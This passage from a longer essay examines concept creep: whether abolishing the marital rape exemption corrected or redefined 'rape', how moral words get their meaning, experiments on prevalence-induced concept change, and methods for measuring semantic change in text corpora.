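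But Hale argued from the wife's supposed consent, which would be irrelevant unless rape depended on whether the woman had agreed. The Scottish jurist Baron Hume, whose treatise came out in 1797, likewise held that a husband could not rape his wife, but added that he could be guilty as an accessory if another man raped her. If rape had been a wrong against the husband alone, a husband who helped would have wronged nobody. The English exceptions also depended on whether the wife's consent had ended. Some people at the time drew the conclusion that the jurists missed. John Stuart Mill complained in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that a husband could force sex on his wife against her will, and called it the lowest degradation of a human being. It seems most likely that Hale and his followers had something close to today's concept, but falsely believed that a wedding vow amounts to consent on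 every later occasion.

The judges who abolished the marital rape exemption disagreed about whether it had always been a mistake. The New York court thought it "irrational and absurd" ever to imply consent to rape. In the House of Lords, Lord Keith accepted that Hale's proposition had reflected the conditions of its time, but said married women's status had since changed "out of all recognition". On his account, people changed marriage first and the law then caught up. Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, makes a similar objection to Moody-Adams, arguing that social and economic conditions are the main cause of moral progress and that beliefs and institutions change together. Hermann and Lord Keith may well be right about why the exemption lasted so long. But the New York court seems right about consent, because a law can deem a woman to have consented without making it true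 that she did.

S.W., another husband, raped his wife in September 1990, six months before the Court of Appeal's ruling, and a jury convicted him in April 1991. He complained that the courts had punished him for something that was not a crime when he did it, which the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. The European Court had to decide whether English judges had clarified an old offence or created a new one. According to *Criminal Law Change not retrospective*, the court asked whether the development was foreseeable and "consistent with the essence of the offence". It rejected S.W.'s complaint. West (2025) recounts in *Wives Too Are Human Beings* that the court also appealed to human dignity and a civilised idea of marriage. These are good reasons for abolishing the exemption, but they don't show that the old offence had covered husbands.

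Four members of the European Commission of Human Rights, which had considered the case first, dissented. Loucaides (1994) wrote in their dissent in *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* that abolishing a husband's immunity for raping his wife did more than adapt "the original concept of the offence" to new circumstances. He fully agreed that the immunity was offensive. So people can agree that an act is wrong and that the law should punish it, and still disagree about whether the concept has changed.

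Hale's premise also survived for a while in French divorce law. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Refusal of sex on demand in marriage still considered "fault" in French divorce* (2025) describes a woman who sued for divorce in 2015, accusing her husband of violence among other things. He replied that she was at fault because she had neglected her marital duties for several years, and the French courts sided with him. In January 2025 the European Court held that those courts had violated her right to respect for private life, since consent to marriage is not consent to future sex. Judges had already rejected Hale's rule in criminal law for the same reason. The use of this reasoning in a case with no criminal charge is easier to explain if the judges had found an error than if they had merely redefined a word.

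### What fixes the meaning of a moral word

Whether people in the past were mistaken also depends on what gives their words meaning. "Cruel", for example, is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick concept, one that both evaluates and describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives Williams's two conditions. Such a concept is "action-guiding" (the cruelty of a punishment is a reason against it) and "world-guided" (whether a punishment is cruel depends on what it is like). A headmaster in 1900 might have said that caning a ten-year-old for bad spelling is not cruel, while a teacher today might say it is.

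On one theory, a word's meaning depends on how a community uses it. In the simplest version, "cruel" applies to whatever competent speakers of the period call cruel. If speakers in 1900 generally didn't call ordinary canings cruel, the headmaster's sentence was true in the English of 1900, while the teacher's is true in today's English. The two sentences don't contradict each other, just as a Briton who says football is played with a round ball doesn't contradict an American who says it isn't. On this view, the widening of "cruel" changed how people use the word but didn't correct an earlier error.

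This version implies that a community can't be wrong about cruelty as long as its members agree, which is hard to believe. In a more plausible version, the use of a word also includes how speakers argue and correct themselves. The headmaster might call it cruel to whip a horse when the whipping does no good. If caning doesn't improve spelling, then by his own standard the caning is cruel too. So this version allows that the headmaster can be mistaken, but only by standards that people already held in 1900.

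On another theory, a word refers to what it tracks in the world. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that "water" referred to H2O centuries before anyone knew chemistry, because H2O was the stuff people were dealing with when they used the word. Richard Boyd extended this to morality in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He argued that a term refers to the property that causally regulates its use. A property does this when causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property.

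Suppose that the property behind "cruel" is readiness to cause serious suffering without need. Children's distress, doctors' reports and reformers' arguments would all push usage towards this property, in 1900 as much as today. The headmaster and the teacher would then be disagreeing about the same thing, and if caning causes serious suffering and isn't needed, the headmaster is wrong. A wider use of "cruel" corrects the concept if it brings usage closer to the property and inflates it if it takes usage further away. This account gives defenders of the wider concepts what they need, but only if the same property regulated the word in both periods.

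It would be difficult to show this for "harm". *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* (Fritzsche and Unruh, 2026) compares three accounts of harm. On the first, people suffer harm if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been; on the second, if they are worse off than they were before; and on the third, if they are badly off. If Ana punches Bob in the eye and it swells painfully, he suffers harm on all three. But if the punch only slightly weakens his eyesight, which remains well above average, he suffers no harm on the third account because he isn't badly off. And if Celia would have thrown the same punch if Ana hadn't, he suffers no harm on the first. Concept creep is mostly about less clear cases like these, but the accounts agree on clear cases, so a record of how people classified clear cases in 1900 can't establish which property they were tracking.

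Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a different problem for Boyd in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They imagined a planet whose people use "good" and "right" to judge actions and decide what to do, as people on Earth do. They supposed that on Earth these words track what has good consequences, while on the other planet they track conformity to certain duties, perhaps because its inhabitants feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. If an Earthling says it is right to break a promise to spare a stranger some pain, and a visitor from the other planet says it isn't, Boyd's theory implies that their words refer to different properties and so they don't actually disagree. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because the two disagree about what to do. They conclude that a moral word's meaning can't be fixed by the property it tracks.

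The past could be a Moral Twin Earth. If departure from accepted discipline regulated the use of "cruel" in 1900, Boyd's theory implies, as the simple theory of use does, that the headmaster and the teacher don't contradict each other. Yet a teacher who would take the cane out of the headmaster's hand surely disagrees with him about something. This objection is weaker for "cruel" than for "right", because the descriptive part of "cruel" limits what it can mean. If people in 1900 had used "cruel" only to condemn bad table manners, a historian would translate it differently.

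Boyd's defenders can also reply that people can disagree even if they mean different things by a word. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argued in 2013 that some disputes are about how people ought to use a word, given what depends on its use. This would explain why the quarrel over caning seems like a real disagreement, whichever of these theories is correct. But it doesn't settle who is right, and the claim that wider concepts correct errors is true only if someone was wrong.

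### Whether a revised concept changes the subject

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact and fruitful ones, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this couldn't solve philosophical problems about the everyday concepts. He argued that giving an exact replacement to someone puzzled by an ordinary concept changes the subject without answering their question.

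The same objection applies to definitions of harm. If a parent asks whether more children are bullied than in 1980, and a researcher replies with a count that includes single incidents, the researcher may not have answered the question. Similarly, someone who denied in 1980 that a husband could rape his wife might object that later speakers had given "rape" a new meaning rather than refuted the denial.

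Herman Cappelen answers in *Fixing Language* (2018) that people can stay on the same topic even when the range of things a word applies to changes. Two people with different standards of height may both call a neighbour tall, and a third can truthfully report that they said the same thing. On this view, Hale and Lord Keith were both talking about rape even if the word covered somewhat different cases for each of them.

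This seems a good answer to Strawson, though it leaves unclear how far the range of things a word covers can shift before the topic changes. It also helps critics of wide concepts as much as their defenders, because someone who calls a bad haircut a trauma may still be talking about trauma, and may be wrong about it.

### Tests for telling correction from inflation

Kitsik sets aside the question of what "really" counts as harassment or racism, arguing that metaphysics gives almost no guidance on how to find out, and that it isn't clear why usage should follow the answer anyway. More modest tests compare the reasons for a change in usage with what people accepted before it.

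A change looks like a correction if it rests on reasons that earlier users of the concept already accepted. The end of the marital exemption fits this standard well, since the common law defined rape partly by lack of consent and Hale himself thought consent decisive. Statutory rape, which is sex with someone below the legal age, is less straightforward. Kitsik reports Ishani Maitra's argument that many such cases include consent on any reasonable understanding of it. Calling them rape therefore requires another reason, such as that young people can't give the kind of consent that counts. That may be an excellent reason, but it differs from the one people already had for condemning forcible rape.

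Dropping the repetition requirement from the definition of bullying seems to correct the concept for some cases and inflate it for others. Olweus said that he had required repetition to keep out trivial incidents. A humiliating picture of a classmate posted in a group chat is not trivial, and the classmate may suffer again each time someone forwards it, so Olweus's own reason supports counting it as bullying. But a single shove in a corridor, which can qualify under New Jersey's law, may be the sort of incident he wanted to leave out.

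This test's weakness is that people accept many reasons, some of which conflict or are very general. Hale's contemporaries also believed that wives owed their husbands obedience, which was a reason to keep the exemption. Almost everyone accepts that suffering is bad, and on that ground alone any disappointment could count as harm. Niemi and Young point out that Haslam's warnings rely on a broad idea of harm too, since he worries that people might lose their jobs over infrequent mistreatment and that others might trivialise the experiences of abused children. Both sides can therefore claim to apply reasons that everybody shares.

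Alternatively, one can ask what earlier users of a concept would have judged if they had known all the relevant facts. This works well where they lacked only information. Haslam notes that some compulsive behaviours resemble substance addictions in their neurobiology, course over time and response to treatment. A doctor in 1930 who knew this might have agreed that gambling can be an addiction.

The full-information test works less well for the marital exemption. Hale presumably knew that husbands sometimes forced their wives and that the wives suffered. He could have learned every further fact about their injuries and still kept the rule, because he didn't think a wife's refusal carried the same weight as another woman's. If "full information" includes the fact that the two refusals carry equal weight, the test is circular. If that fact is left out, one of the clearest moral corrections in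 modern law might fail the test. For bullying, researchers could measure how much distress single incidents cause, but a school would still have to decide how much distress is enough for an incident to count.

It may also matter whether the change removed an exception or a condition. The English courts kept the requirement that the woman did not consent and removed the husband's immunity, an exception that the requirement couldn't justify. The newer definitions of bullying drop a condition, which looks more like inflation. Yet whether something is a condition or an exception can depend on how the rule was drafted. New York's legislators had made being unmarried part of the definition. In England, judges disagreed over whether the word "unlawful" in a 1976 statute preserved the immunity until, as *H has no right to sexual intercourse with W* records, the House of Lords decided that the word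 added nothing. Dropping a condition can also be a correction. The common law once required force, fear or fraud for rape. English law now requires only that the victim did not consent and that the accused had no reasonable belief in consent, and few people would want the old condition back.

These tests are most useful when the earlier mistake was an unjustified exception or a factual error. They are much less useful for vertical creep, where people may agree about what happened and why it was bad, but not about whether it was bad enough for the concept to apply. Two schools could accept the same reasons, know exactly how a shove in the corridor affected a pupil, and still disagree about whether to call it bullying.

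## The view that category boundaries move when clear cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) proposed that concepts in general widen when clear cases become rare, as people begin to count cases they would previously have left out. A teacher who breaks up fights every day might ignore a shove in the corridor, for example, while one who hasn't seen a fight all year might report it as bullying. Levari and colleagues offered prevalence-induced concept change as a possible cause of the widening Haslam had described, but took no position on whether that widening was good or bad.

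On this account, concepts of harm could widen as serious harm became rarer, even if nobody's values changed. Levari and colleagues cite Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) for evidence that violence and other social problems have declined, but note that most people believe the world is getting worse. People might believe this because they notice milder problems as the serious ones disappear. Pinker credits the rights movements with the new sensitivity, but the prevalence account depends only on his evidence that harm has fallen.

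Judging by comparison is sometimes sensible. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who starts counting speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out. But a police officer shouldn't start counting jaywalking as assault just because violent crime has fallen.

### The 2018 experiments

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and said whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For about half of the students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the rest, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% for the next three sets of 50, and 6% for the remaining 650. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start. The first group's answers hardly changed.

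Levari and colleagues varied this procedure in four more experiments, then replaced the dots with 60 computer-generated faces, blended from very threatening and unthreatening ones. They asked students whether each person was a threat. In the last experiment, students acted as a research ethics board and approved or rejected short proposals that online raters had already scored. In one clearly ethical proposal, participants would list cities they would like to visit, and in a clearly unethical one, they would lick frozen human faeces. In an ambiguous one, researchers would give participants a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. As unethical proposals became rarer, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

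| Task | Participants | Trials | Share of blue, threatening or unethical items | Effect (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | 12.50 |
| Dots, with a warning that blue would become rarer | 39 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | 21.74 |
| Dots, with no request / a request to be consistent / a request and a prize | 91 | 800 | 50% to 6% | 21.98 / 27.84 / 15.34 |
| Dots, with a gradual / sudden fall | 37 | 800 | 50% to 6% | 15.92 / 15.26 |
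| Dots, with blue becoming more common | 22 | 1,000 | 6% to 50% | −8.13 |
| Faces | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% | 4.84 |
| Research proposals | 84 | 240 | 33% to 4% | 5.10 |

The coefficient b compares how judgments changed over the session in two groups, one that saw the proportions change and one that did not. Zero would mean that judgments changed equally in both groups, and a negative value means the concept narrowed. The values for dots, faces and proposals cannot be compared with one another, because they depend on how the researchers scaled each set of items.

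Neither warning people nor asking them to be consistent prevented the shift. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent participants made it about 30% smaller than in the group that received no special request, and a larger prize might have helped more. Gilbert said in Medical Xpress (2018) that for people who work to reduce a problem, "it isn't always easy to tell when their work is done".

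### Why the boundary moves

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, offers one explanation. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by how many of the recent items rank below it. Suppose that blueness runs from 0 to 100, that people give the two considerations equal weight, and that they call a dot blue if its score is above 0.5:

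score = ½ × (position in the range) + ½ × (share of recent dots that are less blue)

At first the dots are spread evenly, and the boundary is at a blueness of 50. A dot with a blueness of 40 is 0.40 of the way along the range and bluer than 40% of recent dots, so it scores 0.40 and does not count as blue. If only 6% of dots then come from the blue half, the same dot is still 0.40 of the way along the range, but it is bluer than about 75% of recent dots. Its score rises to about 0.58, and people call it blue.

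The boundary has moved to about 35. People will call 35 of every 100 dots blue, the 6 from the blue half and about 29 from the purple half, so they will report a fall from 50 to 35 when the real fall was from 50 to 6. The same arithmetic applies if the scale measures how unethical a proposal is. The itching-plant study is now worse than most proposals the board has recently read, so the board rejects it, although the study hasn't changed.

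The size of the shift depends on the weights. If people considered only an item's position in the range, the boundary would stay at 50. If they considered only its rank, they would keep calling half of all dots blue, however purple the dots became. The theory also predicts that a few extremely blue dots would counteract the shift, because they stretch the range and make an ambiguous dot look less blue by comparison. Levari tested this in 2022, and *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that widening the range of the rare category in this way reduced or eliminated the effect.

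The psychologist Robert Wilson explained the 2018 results by the influence of each trial on the next. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, set out the model, in which the log-odds of answering "blue" are

β₀ + β_f f + β_F F + β_C C

Here f is the colour of the current dot, F summarises the colours of earlier dots, and C summarises the person's earlier answers, with recent trials counting most in both. The β terms are weights, apart from β₀, which is the person's general leaning towards one answer. Earlier dots have a contrast effect, so a run of purple dots makes the next one seem bluer. Earlier answers have the opposite effect, because people tend to repeat their answers. When blue dots become rare, the boundary shifts if the contrast effect is stronger than the tendency to repeat. Wilson found both effects even in people who saw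 constant proportions, and could use them to predict the size of the shift. So the shift may not require a special mechanism for detecting rarity.

Another possible explanation is that people monitor their own answers. Someone who notices that they have said "not blue" twenty times in a row may feel that a "blue" is due. That would be a response habit rather than a change in their concept of blue. But Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, found a related shift when people only rated how similar colours were and did not sort them into categories. Their perceptions of similarity changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. Response habits may contribute to the effect, but they probably don't explain all of it.

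### Replications and reversals

Devine and colleagues repeated the dot and ethics experiments with 60 adults aged 18 to 35 and 60 aged 60 or over. They give the example of a dot about a third of the way from purple to blue. Among young adults who saw blue dots become rare, 19% called this dot blue in the first 200 trials and 73% in the last 200. Among older adults, the share rose from 30% to 58%. Young adults' rejections of a comparable research proposal rose from 33% to 50%. Across all the proposals, the effect was not statistically significant in older adults.

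This age difference is a problem for the historical argument. Devine and colleagues point out that older people have had the most time to see some kind of case become rarer, so their concepts should have moved furthest, but their concepts moved least in the laboratory.

The closest test of this view on a harm-related concept is a German study, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024), in which 138 students judged whether each of 240 short descriptions was part of a mental illness. Some described clear symptoms, such as being unable to tell what is real from what is imagined, and others described ambiguous behaviour, such as having few social contacts and tending to withdraw. As clear symptoms became rarer, students became more likely to judge a description part of an illness. The effect was small (an odds ratio of 1.66, where 1 means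 no effect) and only moderately reliable (p = 0.02). Students also became more likely to judge the clear symptoms this way, so part of the shift may have been a greater general readiness to say yes.

There is some evidence of the reverse effect for trauma. In 2023, Jones, McNally, Levari and another colleague found that descriptions of traumatic events narrowed people's concept of trauma. The prevalence account predicts this if the descriptions made severe cases seem more common.

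Studies of body size have had mixed results. In 2022 Devine and colleagues showed 419 young women pictures of female bodies and raised the share of thin ones from 50% to 94%. The women became more likely to judge bodies of ambiguous size overweight (β = 3.85). Clearer Thinking, which runs a project to replicate psychology experiments, repeated the study with 201 women in 2024 and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant (β = 0.53, p = 0.26). It attributes this to a flaw in the original design. The effect was strongest for bodies with a body mass index of roughly 23 to 32, but the experiment classed these as overweight and so rarely showed them once most of the bodies were thin. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the effect, though the original result is also less secure than it seemed. Albrecht and Spektor add that later work found no such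 shift in judgments of men's bodies, which is hard to explain if the effect depends only on how often each body size appears.

In many other studies, rarity has the opposite effect. When people search for rare targets, they usually miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, as *How one block of trials influences the next* explains. In a simulated baggage check, people missed many more weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. The problem also affects people who label data for AI systems. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), participants missed an average of 51.1% of targets in one condition where targets made up 10% of cases.

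*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that the direction in which the boundary moves depends largely on whether people learn if they were right. In the study, 51 online participants judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. In both conditions, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rare, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they had no feedback, and fewer when they had it. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are calling a dot blue when it isn't, and people who can see this become more cautious about doing so.

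A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, had similar results. Those who received feedback in the first half did not widen the category in the second half, when they received none. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. The 106 participants who received feedback missed targets more often when targets were rare, while the 98 who received none missed no more than usual but raised more false alarms.

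Feedback may also explain a result from machine learning. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence of examples in which one category became rare halfway through. On a test set where that category was rare, the network correctly classified almost all of the common items but only 61% of the rare ones, the reverse of the shift that Levari and colleagues found in people. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that people must have some mechanism that simple learning from a sequence lacks. But the network learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback, and people who receive feedback show the same bias as the network.

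### From minutes to decades

These experiments are evidence against the simple view that perceptual concepts are stable and value concepts are unstable. "Blue" is clearly a perceptual concept, and its boundary moved easily. In the examples Devine and colleagues give, young adults' judgments of the dot changed by 54 percentage points and their judgments of the proposal by only 17. Timing may explain some of this difference, because the dots came less than a second apart and the proposals several seconds apart, so it doesn't show that perceptual concepts are less stable. The experiments also don't show whether the meanings of colour words have shifted over decades.

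Value concepts may still be more prone to the effect in ordinary life than colour concepts, because people get less feedback on them. Someone who orders blue curtains and receives purple ones soon learns that the shop defines blue differently. A teacher who reports a shove as bullying may never learn whether that was right, and colleagues may disagree about it. Rules and court decisions provide some correction, but they can change too. Even in the laboratory, feedback kept people to an arbitrary line, the midpoint of the colour range, which the researchers had chosen.

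For the same reason, the experiments can't settle whether wider concepts of harm are inflated or correct. Levari and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable. Participants gave inconsistent verdicts on the same proposal, so at least one verdict was wrong, but it could have been the earlier one, just as the teacher who broke up fights every day may have been wrong to ignore the shoves.

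The effect would also explain only part of concept creep. In each experiment the items varied along a single scale, so the shift resembles vertical creep. It doesn't obviously explain horizontal creep, such as the spread of "bullying" from playgrounds to offices. Committees also made many of the changes, after arguing over the wording of a definition for months or years. Their members may have been subject to contrast effects too, but they were not making snap judgments about one case after another. Devine and colleagues warn that real judgments are often hours, days or months apart, and that it is unclear whether the effect survives such gaps.

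To attribute decades of creep to falling harm, researchers would first need to show that clear cases became rarer, using a measure that did not widen along with the concept. Homicide is a good candidate because a death is hard to redefine. McGrath and Haslam note evidence that life in Western societies is becoming safer, but the rise of harm-related words in books, which Haslam and colleagues cite, began around 1980. The American homicide rate had roughly doubled over the previous two decades and did not begin its long fall until the early 1990s. On the prevalence account, concepts of violence should have been narrowing in those years, as "blue" did when blue dots became more common. Moynihan complained of something close to this narrowing in 1993. However, homicide is only one kind of harm, and others may have declined earlier.

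Milder harms such as bullying are harder to measure. Olweus's surveys recorded more victims in 2001 than in 1983, which would be evidence against the prevalence account if pupils had understood the question the same way both times. A better survey would have pupils report specific acts, such as being punched or having money stolen, and leave out the word "bullying".

Researchers would also need to know which cases people encountered, which may not match the cases that occurred. Someone in a peaceful town may see several murders a week on the news. If severe cases became rarer in life but more common on screen, the prevalence account would not lead to a clear prediction. Levari's 2022 result suggests that a few extreme examples might cancel the shift in category boundaries.

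The most useful evidence would come from comparing places where serious harm declined at different times. If the prevalence account is right, schools where violence fell early should have started to count milder incidents as harm early, even if their staff held the same values as staff elsewhere. If violence later returned, those schools should stop counting some of the milder incidents. People who had widened the concept because they came to see such incidents as wrong would have no reason to narrow it again.

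## How a change of meaning is measured in text

Researchers study what a word meant in the past using a corpus, a large collection of dated texts, because they can't go back and survey people in 1975 about borderline cases of trauma. They rely on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from linguistics that a word's meaning shows in the words around it. If "addiction" mostly appears near "heroin" in one decade and often near "gaming" in a later one, its use has changed.

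### From neighbouring words to embeddings

The simplest method is to count, for each decade, how often every other word appears within a few words of the target. Words like "the" appear near everything, so researchers compare each count with what chance would produce. A common score for a word w and a neighbour c is positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI):

PPMI(w, c) = max(0, log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))])

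P(w, c) is the proportion of all pairs of neighbouring words that are made up of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are how often each word occurs overall. If "injury" would appear near "trauma" 10 times by chance but actually appears there 80 times, the ratio is 8 and the score is 3, using base-2 logarithms.

Each word now has a long row of scores, one for every possible neighbour. Singular value decomposition compresses the row to a few hundred numbers while keeping most of the pattern. The program word2vec gets a similar result by adjusting each word's numbers until they predict its neighbours well. The list of numbers that either method produces for a word is called a word embedding. Researchers compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

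Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, built separate word embeddings for each decade of text since 1800. The axes of compressed embeddings are arbitrary, so embeddings from different decades can't be compared directly. To align them, they rotated each decade's embeddings to fit the next decade's as closely as possible. They then checked the results against 28 documented shifts in meaning, such as the change in "broadcast" from scattering seed to transmitting signals. On the full English Google Books collection, the word2vec embeddings showed the correct direction for all 28 shifts.

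Aligning embeddings from different decades can add noise. Vylomova and Haslam avoided alignment by training one set of embeddings on their whole corpus and then continuing to train a separate copy on each decade.

### Breadth, displacement and intensity

Semantic displacement is the distance between a word's embeddings in two periods, t and t+Δ:

displacement = 1 − cos(w_t, w_t+Δ)

This measures how much a word's typical company has changed, but not whether its meaning has widened, narrowed or been replaced. Semantic breadth comes closer to the idea of concept creep because it measures how varied a word's contexts are within one period:

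breadth = 1 − (average of cos(u_i, u_j) over all pairs of uses)

The terms u_i and u_j are lists of numbers, each representing one use of the word. In *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) drew 50 sentences containing the word from each decade of psychology abstracts. They averaged the embeddings of the neighbouring words in each sentence, compared every sentence with every other, and repeated the draw ten times. They acknowledged that the method mainly captures horizontal creep. A word that comes to cover milder cases of the same kind might keep much the same subject matter, so its measured breadth would hardly change.

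Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, added two other dimensions, sentiment and intensity. For both, they took the words up to five places either side of the target and looked up ratings that people had given those words on scales from 1 to 9. The sentiment ratings run from extremely unhappy to extremely happy, and the arousal ratings, which they used for intensity, from extremely calm to extremely agitated:

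intensity = Σ (f_c × a_c) / Σ f_c

In this formula, f_c is how often the neighbour c appears near the target and a_c is its arousal rating. The researchers then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. They also measured intensity by the share of the target's uses that came with one of 11 intensifiers, such as "severe".

In this framework, a rise in breadth corresponds to horizontal creep, and a fall in intensity corresponds to vertical creep. Sentiment measures whether a word has gained more positive or negative associations, and doesn't correspond to either kind of creep.

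Intensity is only a rough measure of vertical creep. The arousal ratings were published in 2013 and are the same for every decade, so the score doesn't reflect any change in how strong the neighbouring words sound. The score could also fall because researchers began to write about questionnaires and samples, which are described in calm words even in a study of torture. Intensifiers are also ambiguous, since writers may add "severe" because they are discussing worse cases or because the unmodified term no longer implies severity.

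No historical dataset records the true changes along these dimensions, so Baes, Merx and colleagues (2025) created artificial ones in *LSC-Eval*. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrite real sentences containing six terms, including "trauma" and "abuse", to make them more or less intense. To simulate greater breadth, they swapped the target word into sentences about related terms. They then replaced 20% to 100% of the real sentences with these artificial ones. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of artificial sentences moved the intensity score by 0.64 standard deviations in the intended direction and raised the breadth score by 0.43. When the researchers mixed real and artificial sentences evenly across the samples, the trend disappeared.

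They also tested a leading general-purpose measure of semantic change, which largely failed to detect changes in intensity. A study that used only that measure could therefore miss vertical creep. These tests show that the newer measures respond when a word's use changes, but not whether they also respond when its meaning stays the same.

### How breadth can rise under a fixed definition

Suppose a researcher has three uses of "bullying" from each of two decades. Near each use, the researcher counts only school words, such as "pupil" and "playground", and legal words, such as "tribunal" and "damages".

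| Use | 1980s (school words, legal words) | 2000s (school words, legal words) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Second | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Third | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |

The cosine of two uses is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. Every use here has a length of 5, so the cosine of the first and second uses is (5×4 + 0×3)/25 = 0.8. In the 1980s the three pairs have cosines of 0.8, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.87, so breadth is 0.13. In the 2000s the cosines are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.47, so breadth is 0.53. Displacement is small, though. The distance between the total counts, (13, 6) in the 1980s and (9, 8) in the 2000s, is only about 0.04.

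Suppose the third use in the 2000s comes from a report that a tribunal awarded damages to an office worker bullied by her manager. The concept has crept horizontally, because it now covers adults at work. If the report instead concerns a pupil whose classmates humiliated him every day for a year, the definition has stayed the same, because Olweus would have called that bullying in 1978. The only change is that people have started taking schools to court. The neighbouring words could be identical in the two reports, so breadth would rise from 0.13 to 0.53 either way.

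In *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, Baes and Haslam (2026) found something similar in real text. They collected 109,940 sentences containing "schizophrenia" from American news published between 1985 and 2025. The word's breadth rose by about 0.0004 a year, or 0.015 over the period. They sorted the uses into three senses: the psychiatric condition, the mistaken idea of a split personality, and a metaphor for contradiction, as when a columnist calls a government's policies schizophrenic. The psychiatric sense made up 92% to 96% of the uses they could classify in every five-year period.

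The automatic sorting was poor at telling the two rarer senses apart. For example, the sentence it ranked as the clearest metaphor was about the belief that schizophrenia means a split mind. But the psychiatric sense also dominated when two people labelled 200 sentences from across the period by hand, and they agreed that 180 were psychiatric.

The word "schizophrenia" had spread into more kinds of reporting, including stories about treatment, court cases and policy. Baes and Haslam think this best fits horizontal creep, in which a word comes to cover new kinds of things. That seems to overstate the change, because a defendant with schizophrenia has the same illness as a patient in a clinic. The word was probably being used in new contexts rather than applied to new conditions.

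### Word frequency and small samples

Even random variation can look like a change of meaning. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, proved that two samples of the same word's uses will, on average, be some distance apart even if nothing has changed. Let x and y be embeddings of the word from two independent samples, scaled to length 1. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos(x, y), and its expected value is twice the sum of the variances of the numbers in x. Therefore:

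expected value of (1 − cos(x, y)) = sum of the variances of the numbers in x

Embeddings of rare words vary more from sample to sample because they are based on fewer uses, so rare words seem to change more. To see how much this matters, Dubossarsky and colleagues took short passages of English fiction from 1900 to 1999 and shuffled them randomly between decades, which removed any real change over time. Measured change was lower in the shuffled text but still above zero. The correlation between measured change and word frequency was almost the same, at −0.748 in the real text and −0.747 in the shuffled text. Frequency explained 67% of the variance in measured change in the real text and 56% in the shuffled text. These results undermined some proposed laws about which words change fastest.

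A second control used 30 samples from books of a single year, 1999, and rarer words again seemed to change more. Much of the problem came from compressing the embeddings. With uncompressed PPMI scores, frequency explained only 8% of the variance in the real text and almost none in the shuffled text. As another remedy, *Word Embeddings* (2020) proposes averaging several aligned embeddings of the same period so that some of the noise cancels out.

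*A Wind of Change* (2019) reports that measures of a word's breadth, or how scattered its contexts are, also depend strongly on the word's frequency and the size of the corpus. Drawing the same number of sentences from each period helps correct for this. Baes and Haslam limited each year to 500 sentences and found almost the same rise in breadth for "schizophrenia" as without the limit. When they instead controlled statistically for the number of sentences per year, the rise shrank by nearly half but remained significant, and a measure of movement in the word's average use no longer showed any trend.

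A more direct way to check whether frequency affects a word's measured meaning is to delete some of the word's uses at random and measure again. Any systematic change must come from frequency, because the word is the same. *Communicative need modulates competition in language change* (2020) describes a test of this kind that removed between 10% and 99.9% of uses.

Controlling for frequency can also hide real creep. A concept that covers more cases will probably come up more often, so the widening may cause some of the rise in frequency. If the trend remains after the control, there is good evidence that frequency alone didn't produce it, but a trend that disappears is harder to interpret.

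Small samples are a particular problem in the early decades. The corpus of psychology abstracts goes back to 1930, but Vylomova and colleagues started their analysis in 1980 because there was too little earlier text on some concepts. Vylomova and Haslam accepted as few as 20 uses per decade, and suspected that "harassment" looked narrow in the 1980s partly because the word was rare. When there are only a few early articles, they may resemble one another because the same researchers wrote them. Repeated sampling shows how uncertain a score is but can't make up for the lack of text.

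The safest way to handle periods with few uses of a word is to set a minimum number and drop the periods that fall below it, but this can remove the period of most interest. The DSM extended trauma from bodily to psychological injury in 1980, so an analysis that starts in that year has no baseline from before the change.

### Changes in what gets published

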